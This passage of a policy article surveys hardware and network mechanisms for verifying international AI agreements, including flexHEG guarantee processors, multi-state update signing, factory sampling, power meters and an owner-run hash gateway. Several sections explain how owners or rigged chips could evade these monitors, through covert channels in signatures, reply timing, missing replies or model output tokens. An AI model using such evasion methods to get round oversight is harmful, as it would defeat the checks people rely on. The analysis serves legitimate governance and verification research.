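These updates could bring back the kill switch. Suppose seven states control the updates and five must sign each one. Any five can impose a rule on the other two, and any three can shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next update. Requiring all seven signatures would protect each state from unwanted rules, but it would also let any one state shut down every chip.

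Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider keeping old updates valid for longer when states disagree, and giving chips baseline rules to fall back on. A simpler option is to use flexHEGs only for verification. Petrie and colleagues say this would give states no new coercive power, which seems right as long as the compulsory updates are also dropped.

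| Feature | Fear it addresses | Fear it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Combined claims | Reports will reveal the owner's work | The signatures may carry hidden bits |
| Open design | The monitor has secret functions | The manufactured monitor may differ, or the AI chip may have secret functions of its own |
| Sealed enclosure | The owner will falsify reports | The owner can't look inside its own device |
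| Self-contained tamper response | A rival will destroy the chips remotely | A false alarm may destroy them |
| Rules that several states must approve | One rival will change the rules alone | Other states may outvote the owner or withhold an update |

The open design would cover the guarantee processor and enclosure, but not necessarily the accelerator. Because the guarantee processor controls the accelerator's connections, a rigged accelerator could not easily send secrets out, but it could still stop working on a date its designer had chosen.

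### Making the monitor together

An open design can contain a subtle weakness, as Dual_EC did. Aarne and Petrie think rivals could make such a weakness much harder to introduce by designing the monitor together and requiring a justification for every choice. If the rivals could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

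A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little unless the other had the same one. States outside both blocs could also rely on the device, provided the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the security parts' share of the chip's cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. A more serious drawback for an owner who fears a kill switch is that either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor disagree.

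Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They reject this swap for guarantee processors, because the maker could use a deliberate flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

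The factory would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, an observer from each major bloc, and machines that will make a different design only if an international representative authorises it. The factory would send finished processors to randomly chosen test laboratories. Inspectors would then study about one device in 1,000 much more closely and take detailed images of some of these.

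If a factory has rigged *n* devices and inspectors sample a share *p* of the output, the chance that they pick at least one rigged device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one in 1,000 sampled, this gives:

| Rigged devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore much better at catching mass tampering than at catching a few rigged devices. That may be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs, because a cheater would need many chips to break it. Sampling is less useful for keeping a powerful AI model from leaking, since one compromised device might be enough to extract the model, as Aarne and Petrie note.

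A monitor made in a third country would still need these checks. Crypto AG was based in Switzerland, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Wherever the monitor is made, states would have to trust the observers and laboratories, and the arrangement depends on an international body that does not exist yet.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

Monitoring devices outside the chip could be available sooner, because some would work with chips that owners already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes two kinds. *Network taps* would copy the data passing between chips, and *analog sensors* would measure things like electrical power.

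Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each draw 700 watts at full load, or 7 megawatts in total. If the owner's declared work should need 4 megawatts but a power meter shows 7, the inspector has a reason to ask about the other 3. The meter reveals almost nothing about the work, so an owner might accept it easily. But the inspector needs a good estimate of how much power each kind of work should use, and an owner could hide undeclared work by overstating the power needed for the declared work.

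Network taps provide much stronger evidence but are also more dangerous to the owner, because the data they copy may include its models. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the taps and to analyse the data on a small, separate computing cluster that both can physically secure. Each side would then have to trust its own examination of the taps and the cluster, but not the vendor's claims about the accelerator. A dishonest owner might still invent data and code that pass the checks while hiding what the chips really did.

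Much of this equipment still has to be designed, and the strongest taps would need new hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially.

### A gateway that shows the owner every report

An owner may worry most about what data leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would carry all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and would send the inspector only hashes of the data. The design builds on the "digital perimeter" described in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

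The owner can check what the inspector receives. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without processing it, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The owner knows what data went in, so it can calculate the hashes and compare them. Each piece of data has only one correct hash, so a correct hash cannot carry the kind of hidden message that Simmons found in signatures. The owner also controls the last device on the line, which releases the hashes on a regular schedule so that their timing carries no message.

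The inspector also needs protection from the owner. Ordinary internet traffic contains some arbitrary numbers that an owner could use to smuggle out the results of secret work. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce each one, both sides commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the owner commits to 1011 and the inspector to 0110, the gateway adds them digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and gets 1101.

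Later, the inspector can pick a hash and require the owner to send the data behind it to a secure facility, which reruns the computation. If one record in 1,000 is false, an inspector who picks 3,200 at random has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false record.

This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but both must trust the splitters, the building's security and the facility that reruns the work. An owner could still hide messages in the answers an AI model gives its users, because reruns don't reproduce those answers perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens each per second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. The researchers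 treat this as a worst case. Making the computation exactly repeatable would shrink the leak.

The gateway has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that similar equipment already runs at that speed, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

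### Two numbers from 10,000 chips

The choice between a vendor's service and an owner's gateway matters even when the state discloses very little. Suppose a state runs 10,000 accelerators from a company in a rival country, all in one building with eight to a server, and agrees to tell the rival's inspectors only the chips' location and number.

Under a vendor-run service like Fleet Intelligence, a program on each of the 1,250 servers sends the vendor an inventory every hour and health readings every minute, for a total of 30,000 inventories and 1.8 million sets of readings a day. The chips sign proofs of their identity, and the vendor's computers estimate where the chips are from how long they take to reply. The vendor then counts the serial numbers and gives the inspectors the two agreed facts.

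The inspectors' government could obtain much more data, because a court could order the vendor to hand over the rest of what it holds. The owner can see what its servers send but cannot track the data after that. The owner could switch off the health readings, but the vendor would still know the serial numbers and when each chip had replied.

With an owner-run gateway, the inspectors send a new random number to the gateway, which passes it to every chip. Each chip signs the number using a method that allows only one valid signature. The gateway checks the signatures and sends them to the inspectors in one report. If each signature and chip identity together take up 100 bytes, the report for 10,000 chips is one megabyte, and the owner can examine all of it before it leaves.

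The vendor receives nothing under this arrangement, but the inspectors still need its list of genuine chips so that the owner can't invent some. They also need a prompt reply, because they use the reply time to work out how far away the chips could be. Holding the signatures for 10 milliseconds to remove any message hidden in their timing would add 1,000 km to that distance. The two sides could agree on one millisecond, which adds only 100 km, and put the inspectors' timing server close to the building.

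A rigged chip could also send information by not replying. If any ten of the 10,000 chips fail to reply, there are about 2^111 possible combinations of missing replies, so a single report could carry 111 hidden bits, most of a modern encryption key. The gateway could prevent this by sending only the total number of replies, since a number from 9,990 to 10,000 carries fewer than four bits. But then the inspectors would have to trust the owner's count, unless a device that both sides had examined did the counting. FlexHEG's guarantee processors would serve as that device.

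| Party | Vendor-run service | Owner-run gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | What its servers send, but not what happens to it afterwards | The entire report |
| Vendor | Serial numbers, reply times and any readings left switched on | Nothing |
| Inspectors | Location and count, on the vendor's word | Location and the identity of every chip that replied, or only the total if both sides trust the counter |
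| Inspectors' government | Potentially everything the vendor holds | What the inspectors receive |

The two states might not need the chips to report their own location and number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitored gates and cameras, with START as a precedent, and estimates that states could have them in less than two years. Inspectors could also visit and check servers at random. If the owner had emptied a tenth of the 1,250 servers, a check of 50 would miss all the empty ones only about once in 200 visits. The owner would have to let foreign inspectors into the building, but it could see where they went and what they examined.

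### What states could use today

Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ratings most relevant here:

| Rating | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection, and rough estimates from a building's power use |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, and registries of chips |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG claims, and off-switches in hardware |
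| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

A network of several dozen servers for checking chip locations might cost less than $1 million over several years. Adding full monitoring to chips would take leading manufacturers 18 months to four years, and another four years would pass before enough data centres had the new chips. Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", because many states would refuse to give anyone that power.

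Tests in 2025 and 2026 covered parts of these systems. Ansari noted that confidential computing on GPUs, which can help prove what software a GPU is running, did not yet work across several GPUs. But according to *Nvidia's Rubin* (Techverda, 2026), Nvidia announced a system in January that extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. Wang et al. (2025) built and evaluated ccAI, a prototype that handles the data packets travelling between an accelerator and the rest of its computer. It is meant to protect users' data, but a guarantee processor would have to sit in much the same place.

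Petrie and colleagues suggest basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how the German laboratory attacked the manufactured chip by measuring its physical side effects and causing faults. The laboratory's tools are also open, so a suspicious government could repeat the experiments.

Enclosures seem to be at an earlier stage. A recruitment post by jonathan h says the start-up TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but the company was then hiring engineers to design and prototype its hardware. A laboratory at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative planned to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations later. Nobody appears to have tested a complete flexHEG yet.

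### Does the chip match the plans?

A buyer cannot tell from a published design whether the factory followed it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed the available ways to check, concluded that none is sufficient alone, and recommended combining several. FlexHEG's proponents broadly agree. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the open design with scans of randomly selected chips, and Aarne and Petrie would add supervision of the factory.

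The comparison should be easier for a guarantee processor than for an accelerator. Inspectors would have the design files, which Nvidia's customers lack, and the processor could be small. A manufacturer might also use older technology, whose larger circuits laboratories have had more success checking. But the guarantee processor has to handle everything that enters or leaves a very fast AI chip, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out how much this would slow the chip down. If only a processor made with newer technology could keep up, it would be harder to inspect.

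Cankaya and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting each side watch the other's components. A rigged processor in their gateway can leak little if the owner sees everything it sends, but this would not stop a hidden function from shutting down the accelerators behind the gateway.

### What happens after an update?

FlexHEG might need an update every three months, and each update can invalidate earlier inspections. Its proponents reply that several states would have to sign each update and could all read the code first. David Dalrymple, who came up with the original concept, offers another reason for optimism in his talk *flexHEG*. He says that an American military research programme called HACMS showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. They do this through *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves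 as its specification requires.

If each update came with such a proof, a state could check it without trusting whoever wrote the code. That would be much better than comparing version numbers. However, the specification might omit something important, and a proof about software would not rule out a fault in the circuits. Urgent repairs would also be awkward, because once the signatories had the code for a repair, their intelligence services would know about the flaw while the chips were still vulnerable.

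### Why would the dominant exporter share control?

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The country can already attach conditions to exports without giving China or Brazil a say in how a chip's monitor works.

O'Gara and colleagues reply that reliable monitoring might let vendors sell chips even in rival countries. But they concede that governments might have to be extremely confident in the monitoring before they relaxed any controls.

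Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues from the importers' side that restricting access to AI models pushes people towards systems that nobody supervises. He favours hardware checks such as flexHEG under an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. His argument is better at explaining why an importing country might accept such checks than why Washington would give up control of them.

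Petrie and colleagues rely more on fear. They expect major states to accept a comprehensive agreement only if they come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. In their simple model, an agreement is stable if three things are true:

- A state that broke it would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that followed.
- Racing would carry at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.
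- States would not consider winning much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as keeping it, which is close to break-even. If the leading state thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning, the figure would rise to about 1.2, and the state would do better to break the agreement. Under this model, cooperation looks reasonable for evenly matched rivals but unattractive to a state confident of its lead.

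Such confidence may not last. Ansari warns that these mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that China is spending heavily to end its dependence on them. The United States therefore has a reason to agree on shared monitoring while its chips are still hard to replace, though China has a reason to wait until it needs them less.

Petrie and colleagues describe a gradual route in which companies first develop the technology for their own security and to satisfy American export controls, and governments later adapt it for an international agreement. They admit that no outsiders would have scrutinised how those early chips were made, so states would have to treat them as a temporary solution. On this route, China's first flexHEGs would be devices that American companies had built to enforce export controls against it.
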